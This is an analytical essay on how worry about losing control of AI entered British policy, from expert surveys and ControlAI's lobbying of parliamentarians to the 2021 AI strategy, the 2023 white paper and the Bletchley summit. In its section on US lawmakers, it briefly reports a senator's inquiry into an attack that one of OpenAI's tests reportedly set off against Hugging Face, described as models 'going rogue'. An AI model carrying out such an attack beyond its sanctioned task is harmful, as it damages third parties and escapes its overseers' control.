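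Experts who knew AI safety concepts were more worried. Of those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15 per cent agreed that people can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Experts who knew more about instrumental convergence also tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Field concludes that unfamiliarity "strongly correlated" with low concern, but a correlation of −0.23 accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in answers.

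Some of the relationship comes from including safety researchers, who know the vocabulary because of their jobs and presumably chose those jobs because they were worried. There were probably seven of them, since their average scores all match exact sevenths to two decimals. They averaged 1.29 out of 5 on the off-switch question, which is too low for any of them to have agreed. If all seven knew scalable oversight well, leaving them out would raise the 15 per cent to a little over 20. That is still only about half the figure for people who did not know the term, so this small group does not explain the whole difference.

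The correlation could still reflect causation in either direction. Reading about instrumental convergence may make engineers worry, or engineers who already worry may seek out such reading. A third factor, such as a taste for reasoning about machines that do not exist yet, could produce both. Field suggests that scepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) makes a stronger claim, citing the survey as showing that experts' disagreement "follows partly" from how much they have seen of the arguments, but a survey at a single point in time cannot show that.

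It also cannot correct for who declined to answer. When another group surveyed AI researchers about extinction, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, read the questions and refused to take part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he objected to their "AI-doomer" perspective. Dietterich had considered the arguments and was not persuaded. If people like him also declined Field's survey, it would include too few well-informed sceptics, and the link between knowledge and worry would look stronger than it is.

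The survey also contains good evidence that experts can be concerned without such contact. Seventy-seven per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 63 per cent knew little or nothing of instrumental convergence. If the same people answered both questions, at least 40 per cent agreed despite knowing little or nothing of the concept. The agreement was shallow, since 43 per cent also thought that such risks were overstated. Asking directly about catastrophe may also have raised the 77 per cent figure. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most about AI, and that the answers suggested existential threats were not their main worry.

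### A reading test and a book talk

Field also ran a small randomised experiment, which avoids the bias that arises when people choose what they read. Each respondent read one of four short passages. Three warned about technology: an excerpt by Stuart Russell, the author of a standard AI textbook; an older essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy; and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth, a magazine article about AI that did not mention existential risk, was the control. Respondents rated the same nine statements before and after reading.

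Concern rose slightly, but the increase could have been due to chance, and readers of very different passages reacted similarly. Readers found Russell's excerpt the most convincing. Some objected that their passage extended a trend line far beyond the data.

The experiment was too small to detect a modest effect. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per passage. With answers this spread out, comparing two groups' final ratings would reliably detect only a difference of about one point or more on the five-point scale. One point is more than half the gap between academics and safety researchers on whether catastrophic risks are overstated. Comparing each person's answers before and after makes the test more sensitive, but probably not enough to detect a shift of a tenth or two of a point. The result is evidence against the idea that a few minutes' reading converts AI experts, but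 it offers little evidence about the effect of a year of friendships, courses and shared offices, which is closer to what the communities offer.

A talk at Harvard in March 2026 had a larger effect, on a different kind of audience. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, presented *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He spoke for 13 minutes, answered Greg Kestin's questions and objections for 35, and then took questions from the audience. Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed attendees before and after the event for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

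The average estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or something comparable, if companies carry on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 61 per cent of people did not change their answer. The median rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but this overstates the change because people chose from seven broad ranges and the median moved up by one.

| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
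|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

No comparable audience heard a different talk, and one of the two authors gave this one. People who have just listened to a warning may also feel some pressure to report more worry, and nobody asked the audience again a month later. The audience was also unusual, because its average estimate before the talk was about three times the 16.2 per cent that a 2023 survey of AI researchers had found on a similar question.

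Before the talk, people who knew the arguments well gave no higher estimates than people who barely knew them, as they would have if familiarity reliably raised concern. This may be because people who choose to attend an evening talk about extinction are already worried. After the talk, newcomers raised their estimates most and self-described experts did not raise theirs at all, which fits the weak response among Field's machine-learning specialists. Most ministers and senior officials in early 2023 were newcomers to the subject, so if contact affected them, it probably affected them more than it did researchers. But newcomers may be just as open to a company's arguments or to a television interview with Hinton.

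### Briefing lawmakers

ControlAI, a London non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), has tried to persuade politicians directly. Its campaign in the British parliaments began in late 2024. García Martínez describes the first months, up to May 2025, in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. She first looked for politicians with an interest in AI, but writing to politicians cold worked better than she expected, as long as she kept following up. Many accepted a 45-minute briefing. Of those who did, just over a third sat in the House of Commons, a similar share sat in the Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

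García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85 per cent of them were only somewhat familiar with AI beforehand, mostly from using a chatbot for simple tasks such as help with a speech. One member of staff told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes. A parliamentarian assumed that if a company's AI became too dangerous, the board would stop it.

The briefings relied heavily on other people's authority. García Martínez advises against opening with the claim that AI could cause extinction, because a campaigner lacks the standing to make it convincingly. Instead, she hands the politician the 2023 extinction statement, lets them read the list of signatories, and then explains why such people might be worried. She cites official sources on loss of control, including a speech in which Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, said that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic.

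One in three of the politicians García Martínez met agreed to support the campaign publicly. By February 2026 she had given more than 140 briefings. lgonza and a co-author counted 125 supporters by 5 May 2026, including 93 at Westminster, after more than 160 meetings. They reported that 48.5 per cent of previously uncommitted politicians signed after a meeting. If the figures in both accounts were counted in the same way, the rate in the later meetings was about 60 per cent. García Martínez may have become better at the job, but later politicians also saw a longer list of colleagues who had already signed, and AI had become more capable.

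The same figures imply that many supporters did not need a briefing. A rate of 48.5 per cent over some 160 meetings gives about 78 signatures, so more than 40 of the 125 supporters signed by email, before their meeting began or in some other way. The total had hardly changed by late July 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported more than 125.

The text that they signed is milder than ControlAI's own position. The British version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* contains three points:

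- Nobel Prize winners, scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.
- Specialised AI is beneficial, but superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security.
- Britain should keep its promise to introduce binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

The first point is a summary of what others have said, and the third is a request for something the government had already promised. The statement never mentions loss of control, and a politician could sign it out of concern about terrorists or a hostile state, so a signature is weak evidence of worry about loss of control. Some supporters have shown more commitment than signing requires. In March 2026, eleven MPs sponsored an amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency.

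ControlAI has used the same method abroad, with very different amounts of staff and time:

| Country | Reported meetings | Public supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | More than 160, from December 2024 to May 2026 | 125 |
| Canada | 100 lawmakers in about nine months | Six named, one of them on behalf of the Bloc Québécois's MPs |
| United States | 18 members of Congress, and staff from more than 90 offices, in about nine months | No count published |
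| Germany | No separate figure | One named |

These results do not show that British politicians are easier to persuade. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Canada calls for an international ban on superintelligence, which is a bigger request than the binding regulation ControlAI seeks in Britain. The German page appears to be at an early stage, because its *Campaign Statement* calls on "Canada" to negotiate the treaty. ControlAI's American page reports more than 100 briefings of members of Congress and staff, but most of the offices in the table sent only staff.

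In the United States, the effect of briefings is especially hard to separate from the effect of events. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news story on Representative Dave Min's website, reported that members of Congress voiced fears at a roundtable in April 2026 ranging from chatbots handling government data to fake pornography. Later that year, Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about an attack that one of its tests had set off against Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hawley wrote of "AI models going rogue", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A senator could have reached that view from the news alone, without ever meeting a campaigner.

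ControlAI has no comparison group in any country. It could easily have created one by drawing lots to decide which politicians to invite first, then asking everyone the same questions before briefing the second group. lgonza and the co-author instead compared the campaign with eight others in Britain, on subjects from climate change to Palestine, and judged it among the fastest at recruiting parliamentarians. ControlAI compares less well in their figures if only MPs are counted: it had about 46 after sixteen months, while the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on membership of the European Union, had 87 after about a year. The People's Pledge had the advantage of a popular and familiar cause. In any case, fast recruitment doesn't show that ControlAI changed politicians' minds, because they may have agreed with the statement before they saw it.

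Everyone who has reported these numbers has a conflict of interest. García Martínez works for ControlAI. lgonza and the co-author belong to Torchbearer Community, which ControlAI staff helped to found, and they conclude that ControlAI deserves more funding. They do declare the conflict, and they published their work for criticism. The list of names is at least public, and García Martínez sensibly treats it as better evidence than polite feedback from politicians, who rarely tell visitors that a meeting wasn't useful.

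The meetings very probably caused many of the signatures, because hardly any politician would have endorsed such a statement unprompted. When the campaign began, a year and a half after the extinction statement, lgonza and the co-author could find only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, who had signed a statement on extinction from AI. It is less clear whether the meetings changed beliefs, because nobody recorded what the politicians thought beforehand.

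The campaign is also an imperfect guide to what happened in 2023. It has mostly reached backbenchers, while the prime minister, the president and their officials made that year's decisions. British ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and ControlAI was at about one of them. In the technology department's meetings, companies outnumbered everyone else by nearly nine to one. Some of ControlAI's best material also came from governments. Besides Kyle's speech, García Martínez cites the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit. Neither was available to people trying to persuade Downing Street in early 2023, and the extinction statement did not come out until the end of May.

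## British government documents before ChatGPT, 2012 to March 2023

Oxford had an institute working on the risk of losing control of AI from 2005, and Cambridge had one from 2012. If the presence of effective altruists and rationalists were enough to make a government worry about this risk, the British government should have started worrying well before ChatGPT. The institutes published many of their requests to ministers, so readers can compare them with the documents ministers later issued.

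### The institutes and a decade of mundane risks

The two university institutes were Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, which Tallinn co-founded. Another co-founder, Martin Rees, sat in the House of Lords. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a non-profit that connects policymakers with academics, came later. Its chief executive, Angus Mercer, had been a policy adviser and speechwriter in the international development secretary's office, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's profile *Angus Mercer*. The three groups overlapped; Sophie Dannreuther, for example, was a director of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and was also affiliated with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

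For most of the 2010s, Parliament and the government focused on problems other than loss of control of AI. According to Ritchie and colleagues, a House of Commons committee worried about biased AI systems in 2016 and wanted more study before any regulation. In April 2018 the House of Lords committee that proposed a London summit considered machines far more intelligent than people, but concluded that the real opportunities and risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature".

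The committee set the argument about superintelligence aside even though it knew of the institutes' work. One of its footnotes cited *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on criminal and military misuse that grew out of a workshop run by the Oxford and Cambridge centres.

Boris Johnson, then prime minister, raised extreme risks from AI at the United Nations in 2019, when he asked whether it would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators". Ritchie and colleagues note that no policy immediately followed. The terminator image came from film, so the speech is weak evidence that Oxford philosophers had influenced Johnson.

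### Cambridge's claim to influence

The Cambridge centre has described its own influence in much stronger terms. In a case study titled *Existential Risk*, the University of Cambridge credited the centre's "research and lobbying activity" with leading governments and AI companies around the world to take measures against existential risk. Universities submit such case studies to show their effect on the outside world when British funding bodies periodically grade their research. The grades affect how much public money each university receives.

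The best-supported British example is a group of MPs and peers concerned with future generations. A student affiliated with the centre recommended such a group in a 2018 paper, and the centre's researchers then helped to create it. The group's coordinator testified that it would not exist without the centre's research. The coordinator was hardly neutral, since the centre had hosted the group's secretariat in its first year, but the documentary record is clear. Groups like this can hold events and launch inquiries, but they have no power over policy. Lord Bird, the group's co-chair, also credited the centre with his campaign for a law to protect future generations, which had reached the draft bill stage.

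Other claims have weaker support. The university supplied copies of the centre's advice to the European Commission as evidence of "significant influence" on the Commission's 2020 white paper on AI, but these don't prove that the Commission took the advice. The university also linked OpenAI's decision to delay publishing some results in 2019 to a recommendation in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, both then at OpenAI, co-wrote that report, so OpenAI may have been following its own staff's advice. Half of the twelve items of supporting evidence are testimonials, including one from the president of the Future of Life Institute, which belongs to the same network.

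The University of Cambridge's case study named no change in the British government's policy on AI. It mentioned advice to civil servants, praise from a minister and joint workshops with the government's defence laboratory. In Collier's terms, this comes close to a failed hoop test, because a university with money at stake would surely have led with a change in national AI policy if it had one to report. However, the university had only about 750 words for its examples and had to base them on its philosophers' work. It also wrote the case study before the government issued its most relevant documents, in 2021.

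### What became of Ord's plan

The pandemic strengthened the institutes' argument. Britain had prepared for influenza but was hit by a coronavirus, and Toby Ord, who had co-founded Giving What We Can and worked at Bostrom's institute, warned that the next disaster might be different again. Ord's *Three lines of defence*, submitted as evidence to a parliamentary inquiry, put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. Most of that risk came from unaligned AI, meaning AI that does not pursue what people want, which Ord put at one in ten. He called these rough personal estimates.

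Ord based the plan's structure on how companies manage risk. Small units inside departments would be responsible for particular risks, including one for AI in the business department. A deputy national security adviser, with an office of about ten people, would hold the departments to account. An independent institute with a staff of 13 would check the work of both. The scheme would cost £8.26 million a year, about 30 per cent of it for AI. Ord said that philanthropists might contribute around £5 million and that some twenty experts were interested in the jobs.

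In March 2021 the government published its Integrated Review of security, defence and foreign policy, and promised a national resilience strategy. Ord then reissued the plan with a chief risk officer in place of the deputy adviser, and left the offer of philanthropic money out of its summary. His *Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach* (2021) praised the review for placing "low-probability, catastrophic-impact threats" at the heart of national resilience. This praise was generous, because *Strengthening the UK’s National Resilience* (2021), a summary of the review by the defence think tank RUSI, lists such events last among the kinds of risk the government meant to consider, under one of five priorities.

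In June, eleven people connected with the institutes followed with a longer set of recommendations, Ord, Mercer and colleagues' *Future Proof* (2021). One of the eleven was Markus Anderljung, who later co-wrote the history of British AI policy cited above. Mercer said that the government had to put extreme risks "at the very heart" of its coming strategies on AI and resilience, as the Future of Humanity Institute reported. The group also had good access to government. Ord had advised the Prime Minister's Office and the Cabinet Office, according to the report's biographical note.

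The institutes' clearest success came on 22 September 2021. Near the end of the UK government's *National AI Strategy* is a short passage in which ministers said that they took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. The next few sentences of the passage contain a counterpart to each of Ord's main proposals on AI:

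| Ord's proposal | Yearly cost | The government's promise in September 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| An AI risk unit with three staff | £260,000 | The existing Office for AI would coordinate assessments of long-term AI safety and risks |
| A new body with six experts to track AI progress | £570,000 | A "more precise and timely approach" to monitoring progress |
| A recruitment scheme and 16 posts for AI specialists | £1.62 million | An evaluation of the government's technical expertise |
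| Free computing for safety research and socially useful projects | Not costed | An evaluation of the value of research infrastructure |

The government softened all four. It adopted the name of the risk and the list of topics but replaced posts and money with assessments. In a further action, it committed to working with the security services, the armed forces and leading researchers on how to prevent catastrophic risks. The passage contains no budget or deadline for any of this. Cost is unlikely to have been the obstacle, since the government said at the time that it had invested more than £2.3 billion in AI since 2014.

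Such a close match is unlikely to be a coincidence, and "non-aligned" was not yet an ordinary word in Whitehall. The institutes probably influenced the passage, directly or through officials who had read their work. The match does not prove this, because others could have supplied the same ideas. The UK government credited its AI Council, a group of outside experts, with a key role in the strategy, and researchers at DeepMind also wrote about alignment.

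Five days later, in the Cambridge centre's submission on the resilience strategy, *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk* (2021), Maas, Cooke and colleagues commended the passage on AGI and noted that Johnson had quoted Ord at the United Nations on the day the AI strategy came out. They also welcomed the consultation paper's treatment of catastrophic and existential risks as a category with its own needs, but wanted these risks in the strategy's opening vision, not just in a later section. Ord and Dannreuther likewise saw "grounds for optimism" in the government's new attention to extreme risks, but said the government still needed a concrete plan.

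When the government published its resilience plan, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience called it "a promising step" but said there was more to do to achieve the "fundamental step change" it thought necessary. This suggests that ministers had not adopted Ord's design in full.

AI policy moved away from the institutes' concerns the following year. Ritchie and colleagues report that in July 2022 the government asked regulators to concentrate on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks". Ten months earlier it had said that it took unaligned AGI seriously, but no AGI existed, so a regulator could reasonably have classed the danger as hypothetical. Johnson announced his resignation the same month and his successor, Liz Truss, lasted 49 days, so the institutes had to start again with new ministers.

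### The white paper of March 2023

The government published its white paper on regulating AI on 29 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, when Rishi Sunak was prime minister. It had promised the paper for early 2022. According to a press report later in 2023, the paper dismissed existential risk in four words, "high impact, low probability".

In a box on risk assessment, the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) proposed a central team to monitor AI risks across the economy. The team would cover "'high impact but low probability' risks", including "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence". It would also keep a register of AI risks and identify any that fell outside every regulator's remit. Ord had wanted a central office to do similar work for all extreme risks.

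The rest of the paper better reflects the government's priorities. In her foreword, Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, mentioned physical harm, national security, mental health and jobs. The paper's imaginary examples of harm include fake pornography, biased lending, and a chatbot that recommends a dangerous activity. None involves a system that people cannot control. Just after the sentence on existential risk, the government wrote that its approach "involves tolerating a certain degree of risk". It also thought it was too early to regulate the large models behind products such as ChatGPT.

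The government accepted that the danger belonged on a list, but by calling it "low probability" it rejected the institutes' main argument. Ord had written that extreme risks "are not low in their probability", and a one in ten chance of catastrophe within a century would rank far above most dangers that governments prepare for. An official who thought the probability tiny could reasonably leave the matter to a monitoring team.

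The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk nevertheless welcomed the white paper. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a senior researcher there, called its sentence on existential risk "encouraging" and looked forward to advising the government. The centre also pointed out that the white paper cited *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* and a paper on monitoring AI progress by Jess Whittlestone, formerly of the centre, and Jack Clark. After a decade of work, the institutes had good relations with officials, one sentence in the white paper and citations in its footnotes.

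### Presence without alarm

This record is strong evidence that the communities' presence alone was not enough to draw national attention to loss of control. By March 2023 Britain had had well-connected institutes for more than ten years, and they had given ministers a cheap and detailed plan, but the government had still not funded a body to study loss of control. ChatGPT's release did not immediately change the government's position, since the white paper published four months later still treated the danger as remote. In June Sunak announced a summit, and something that happened, or reached Downing Street, that spring must have contributed to his decision.

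The two university centres spent much of the decade on research, however, and concentrated lobbying for new posts and units began only with the pandemic. A bigger or earlier campaign might have achieved more. Covid also makes the modest success of 2021 harder to interpret, because it had made ministers aware that unlikely disasters happen. The institutes may have needed that shock to get even a paragraph into the AI strategy.

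The paragraph still matters for the competing explanations. By naming "non-aligned" AGI as a serious risk, the government arguably named loss of control. If so, Britain met the first half of the definition of early attention 14 months before ChatGPT. Neither ChatGPT nor the warnings that company heads gave in 2023 can explain the paragraph, which weakens the claim that the communities made little difference, at least to official language. The paragraph is also what one would expect if the communities were necessary but nobody would act on their advice until there was public alarm. It fits equally well with the claim that they sped up and shaped a response that was coming anyway, because British documents alone don't show what ministers would have done in 2023 if nobody had written to them in 2021.

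## How Britain came to hold the Bletchley summit and found a safety institute

In March 2023 the British government devoted one sentence of a white paper to existential risk from AI. By 2 November it had hosted an international summit on the most capable AI systems and opened an institute to test them, including for signs that people might lose control of them. In between, ministers decided to act on advanced AI, chose to focus on extreme risks, and hired people to do the work. The communities played a different part in each step.

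### A taskforce to build AI

In a March update to its Integrated Review of security and foreign policy, the government announced a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. It gave the taskforce £100 million on 24 April. The taskforce began as an industrial project. Ministers said in *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* that the money would pay for infrastructure and for AI in public services, so that Britain had "sovereign" capabilities. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, promised to prioritise safety, saying that businesses and the public would not adopt systems they did not trust. Nothing in the announcement concerned extinction or loss of control.

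Matt Clifford, an investor who chaired the government's agency for high-risk research, advised ministers while they looked for someone to lead the taskforce. TIME credits him with helping to design the taskforce that spring. In June he spoke at an effective altruist conference in London and urged anyone who cared about AI safety to join the government or arrange a secondment. He was therefore in contact with the communities and perhaps sympathetic to them, though a government spokesperson said he was not part of the core movement. He also had ties to the AI industry. The Citizens pointed out that two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, had invested in his company, Entrepreneur First, in 2017.

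Nitarshan Rajkumar, a policy adviser in the technology department, was a doctoral student of David Krueger at Cambridge, and Open Philanthropy had funded Krueger's research. It is unclear when Rajkumar joined the government. A press investigation in September 2023 reported that he joined that April. But he wrote on leaving in August 2024 that the work had taken two years, and UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reported that he had worked in the department's predecessor, which closed in February 2023. If that is right, someone with a link to the communities was in place before the government announced the taskforce. Studying under a grantee is a weak tie, but UKTN also called Rajkumar a leading figure behind the summit. An early start would be slight evidence that the communities helped to shape the government's options, rather than only supplying staff later.

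In mid-April the Financial Times published *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (Hogarth, 2023), an essay by Ian Hogarth, who had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups, including Anthropic. He described a London dinner at which an AI researcher told him that artificial general intelligence was "possible from now onwards". Hogarth was shocked, then angry that a few companies were making decisions about the technology without democratic oversight. He warned that it could escape human control and even destroy humanity. By his figures, only 2 per cent of DeepMind's staff and about 7 per cent of OpenAI's worked on alignment in 2021.

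Hogarth had also signed a Future of Life Institute open letter in March that called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful systems. A LessWrong user reposted his essay and welcomed its positive coverage of alignment. But Hogarth traces his concern to building a robot at university in 2002 and to his later years of investing in AI, so he was a sympathiser whose concern grew largely out of his work. The government had already announced the taskforce when his essay appeared, so the essay did not prompt its creation, but it may have influenced what the taskforce became.

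### The Downing Street meeting

On 24 May Sunak and Chloe Smith, then technology secretary, met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the British institute to this meeting. Sunak recalled all three telling him that progress was speeding up and would matter greatly for the state, employment and national security. He told the newspaper that the speed "was surprising even to them".

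TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives a different account. After a polite discussion of the economy, Sunak surprised his visitors by saying he wanted to talk about risks. According to two people with knowledge of the meeting, he asked why they had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. This can only be the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, but the dates do not fit. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) confirms that the meeting was on 24 May, and the statement came out on 30 May. On 7 June, the government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* described the statement as a warning from "last week".

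The company heads could have signed before the meeting, since the Center for AI Safety had to collect signatures before publishing them, but Sunak would also have needed to see the text in advance. It seems more likely that TIME's sources, speaking long afterwards, confused the order of the meeting and the publication, which were six days apart. They were probably right about what was discussed, because the official account of the meeting lists "existential threats" among the risks covered. Eight weeks earlier, the white paper had treated such threats as improbable.

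The mistake affects the more important question of whether the statement led to the summit. TIME also reports that Sunak used the meeting to invite the three men to the summit. If so, he had decided to hold one before the statement was published, and its publication cannot have been the cause. But the official account does not mention a summit, and describes Britain only as well placed to lead international discussion. Sunak could also have decided in the eight days between the statement and the announcement of the summit on 7 June. The government had not yet fixed a date or venue, and published them only on 24 August, in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK to host world first summit on artificial intelligence safety in November* (2023).

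The Center for AI Safety's statement clearly helped the government justify the summit. The warning appears near the top of the June announcement, and ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers at the time as "in a state of panic" after hundreds of scientists and executives signed. Open Philanthropy was the center's main funder and had given it $5.2 million. This is the clearest link between the communities' money and a British government document that spring, although the statement's authority came from its signatories.

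The case for the communities' influence also depends on whether Sunak was already worried when he met the company heads on 24 May. It is weaker if they persuaded him at the meeting. TIME's account implies that he arrived worried, in which case the worry had an earlier source. Possible sources, only some of which involve the communities, include Hogarth's essay, the call for a pause, Hinton's departure from Google at the start of May, and Hassabis's briefing, if it came before the meeting.

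The meeting's one practical result was an agreement on testing. According to TIME, Sunak persuaded all three companies to let the government test new models before release, and he announced the agreement on 12 June. The promise of "early or priority access" was vague. Officials first asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, but the companies refused. The government dropped the request, which officials privately conceded had been a mistake. Under the eventual compromise, testers would use the companies' servers but would not enter classified information, and the companies would not keep logs of the tests. The government could not have tested unreleased models without the companies' consent, so the institute needed the companies, and nobody has shown that it needed the communities in the same way.

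### From AI to frontier AI

In June the government announced a summit on the risks of AI, "including frontier systems", meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. By September it had narrowed the summit to frontier AI and renamed the Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce.

Hogarth became the taskforce's chair on 18 June. The UK government said in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* that safety research would be a key focus in the months before the summit. Hogarth called the £100 million the largest sum any state had committed to AI safety. In April, ministers had described the same money as an investment in infrastructure and public services. The shift toward safety had begun before his appointment, when the government said after the 24 May meeting that the taskforce would advance "approaches to AI safety".

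Hogarth agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models. The New York Times reports that he sold his stake in Anthropic, a company worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 that might soon be worth $900 billion. It is hard to argue that he took the job to protect that investment, though the sale does not rule out bias.

In July the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Centre for the Governance of AI, both part of the communities, collaborated on a paper about regulating frontier models. Staff from DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft were among the co-authors. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience says in a memo that it presented the paper in Downing Street to the prime minister's special advisers on AI, with senior officials from the technology department present. This is the closest the British record comes to direct, dated evidence that the communities influenced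 the government, but it is not conclusive. The government was already writing about "frontier systems" on 7 June, so ministers did not learn the term from the paper, though it may have encouraged them to drop other subjects from the summit. The paper also doesn't show whether the communities or the companies had more influence, since company staff helped write it.

The press investigation of September 2023 found further links between the communities and the government:

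- Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, was arranging to work in the technology department one day a week before the summit, and was already advising officials informally.
- A civil servant who supported the taskforce helped to teach an introductory AI safety course for BlueDot Impact, which Open Philanthropy also funded.
- Three of four new partner organisations had received money from the communities' donors. They were the Center for AI Safety, the Collective Intelligence Project and ARC Evals, which tested models for dangerous abilities.
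- David Krueger, one of two researchers joining the taskforce, had a $1 million grant from Open Philanthropy.

ARC Evals belonged to the Alignment Research Center, which had received about $6 million from Open Philanthropy, Tallinn's fund and the FTX Foundation, although it had promised to return FTX's $1.25 million. The Citizens later counted more than $2.3 million in grants to Krueger from four of the communities' funders and called him "a very prominent figure" in effective altruism. Krueger described himself as "EA-adjacent", so by his own account he was a sympathiser but not a member. There is stronger evidence that his fellow researcher Paul Christiano was a member. The Citizens found that Christiano had publicly supported effective altruism and had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy when it made its grant to OpenAI, where he worked at the time.

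A government spokesperson denied that effective altruism had influenced AI policy and said that officials had consulted widely. The denial is hard to accept for staffing and partnerships, but more plausible for the original decision to act, because most of these appointments came later. At the conference in June, Clifford told effective altruists that most people in policy did not know arguments that were familiar to his audience. The taskforce's job advertisement then appeared on the EA Forum, and one AI safety researcher described effective altruists as "scrambling" to join the taskforce and the summit. This suggests that they were responding to an opportunity the government had already created.

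Some researchers at the communities' institutes had doubts about the secondments. Luke Kemp of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk said researchers with such close ties to the companies could not regulate fairly. Whittlestone was also concerned about the companies' influence and wanted more independent experts at the summit.

Haydn Belfield, who worked at the same centre as Kemp and identified as an effective altruist, doubted that the lobbyists had got better at lobbying. He said they had been petitioning the government for years, and it was the world that had got worse. The record before 2023 supports him, since ministers had received similar proposals and done little with them. But the same lobbying can have a larger effect when ministers are alarmed, so his remark is stronger evidence against a sudden capture of government than against the communities having influence.

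The table classifies the people known to have taken part in each decision.

| Decision in 2023 | People involved | Ties to the communities |
|---|---|---|
| Set up and fund a taskforce, March–April | Sunak, Donelan, Clifford and possibly Rajkumar | Clifford was a contact; Rajkumar was a grantee's student |
| Seek access to models, 24 May | Sunak, Smith, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei | OpenAI was a past grantee; Hassabis was a contact; Amodei had been a leading figure in effective altruist work on AI |
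| Hold a summit, by 7 June | Sunak; Henry de Zoete and Rajkumar worked on the summit | No known earlier tie for de Zoete |
| Appoint a chair, 18 June | Sunak, Smith and Hogarth | Hogarth was a sympathiser |
| Limit the summit to frontier AI, by September | Ministers and officials, after briefings from outside institutes | Two of the institutes belonged to the communities |
| Choose researchers and partners, by September | Hogarth and the taskforce | Christiano was a member; Krueger and three partner organisations were grantees |
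| Turn the taskforce into an institute, November | Sunak, Donelan, Hogarth and de Zoete | One sympathiser, Hogarth |

De Zoete, Sunak's adviser on AI, led the government's work on the summit and the institute, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. He had earlier been an adviser in the education department, and he joined the school's AI governance programme as a visiting fellow only after the summit. The table is incomplete because announcements rarely name officials, but most of the members and grantees it lists were people the government consulted or hired. The ministers who made the decisions had no known ties.

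### What Bletchley produced

The Bletchley Declaration committed its signatories to little in practice, but it warned of substantial risks from unintended problems of control and of "alignment with human intent". The word "alignment" was unusual in Whitehall in 2021. By late 2023 every leading laboratory used it, so its appearance in the declaration is only weak evidence of the communities' influence.

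Gill, who works at the Institute for Government, a London think tank, judged in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* that the summit's results were about the best anyone could have expected two weeks earlier. A smaller group of governments agreed with the companies that states should test new models. Yoshua Bengio would lead a report on the state of the science, and South Korea and France would host further summits. Before the event, Gill had noted that critics disliked its narrow guest list and focus on doom.

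The discussions at Bletchley were less one-sided than those critics had feared. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, wrote in the Blavatnik School of Government's account that three groups disagreed politely throughout. One feared human extinction, another was optimistic about AI, and the third saw a series of separate, manageable security problems. The first group dominated some discussions but not all. GZERO Media's *UK AI Safety Summit brings government leaders and AI experts together* similarly reports that people had worried beforehand about an effective altruist tilt, but the programme left plenty of room for other views.

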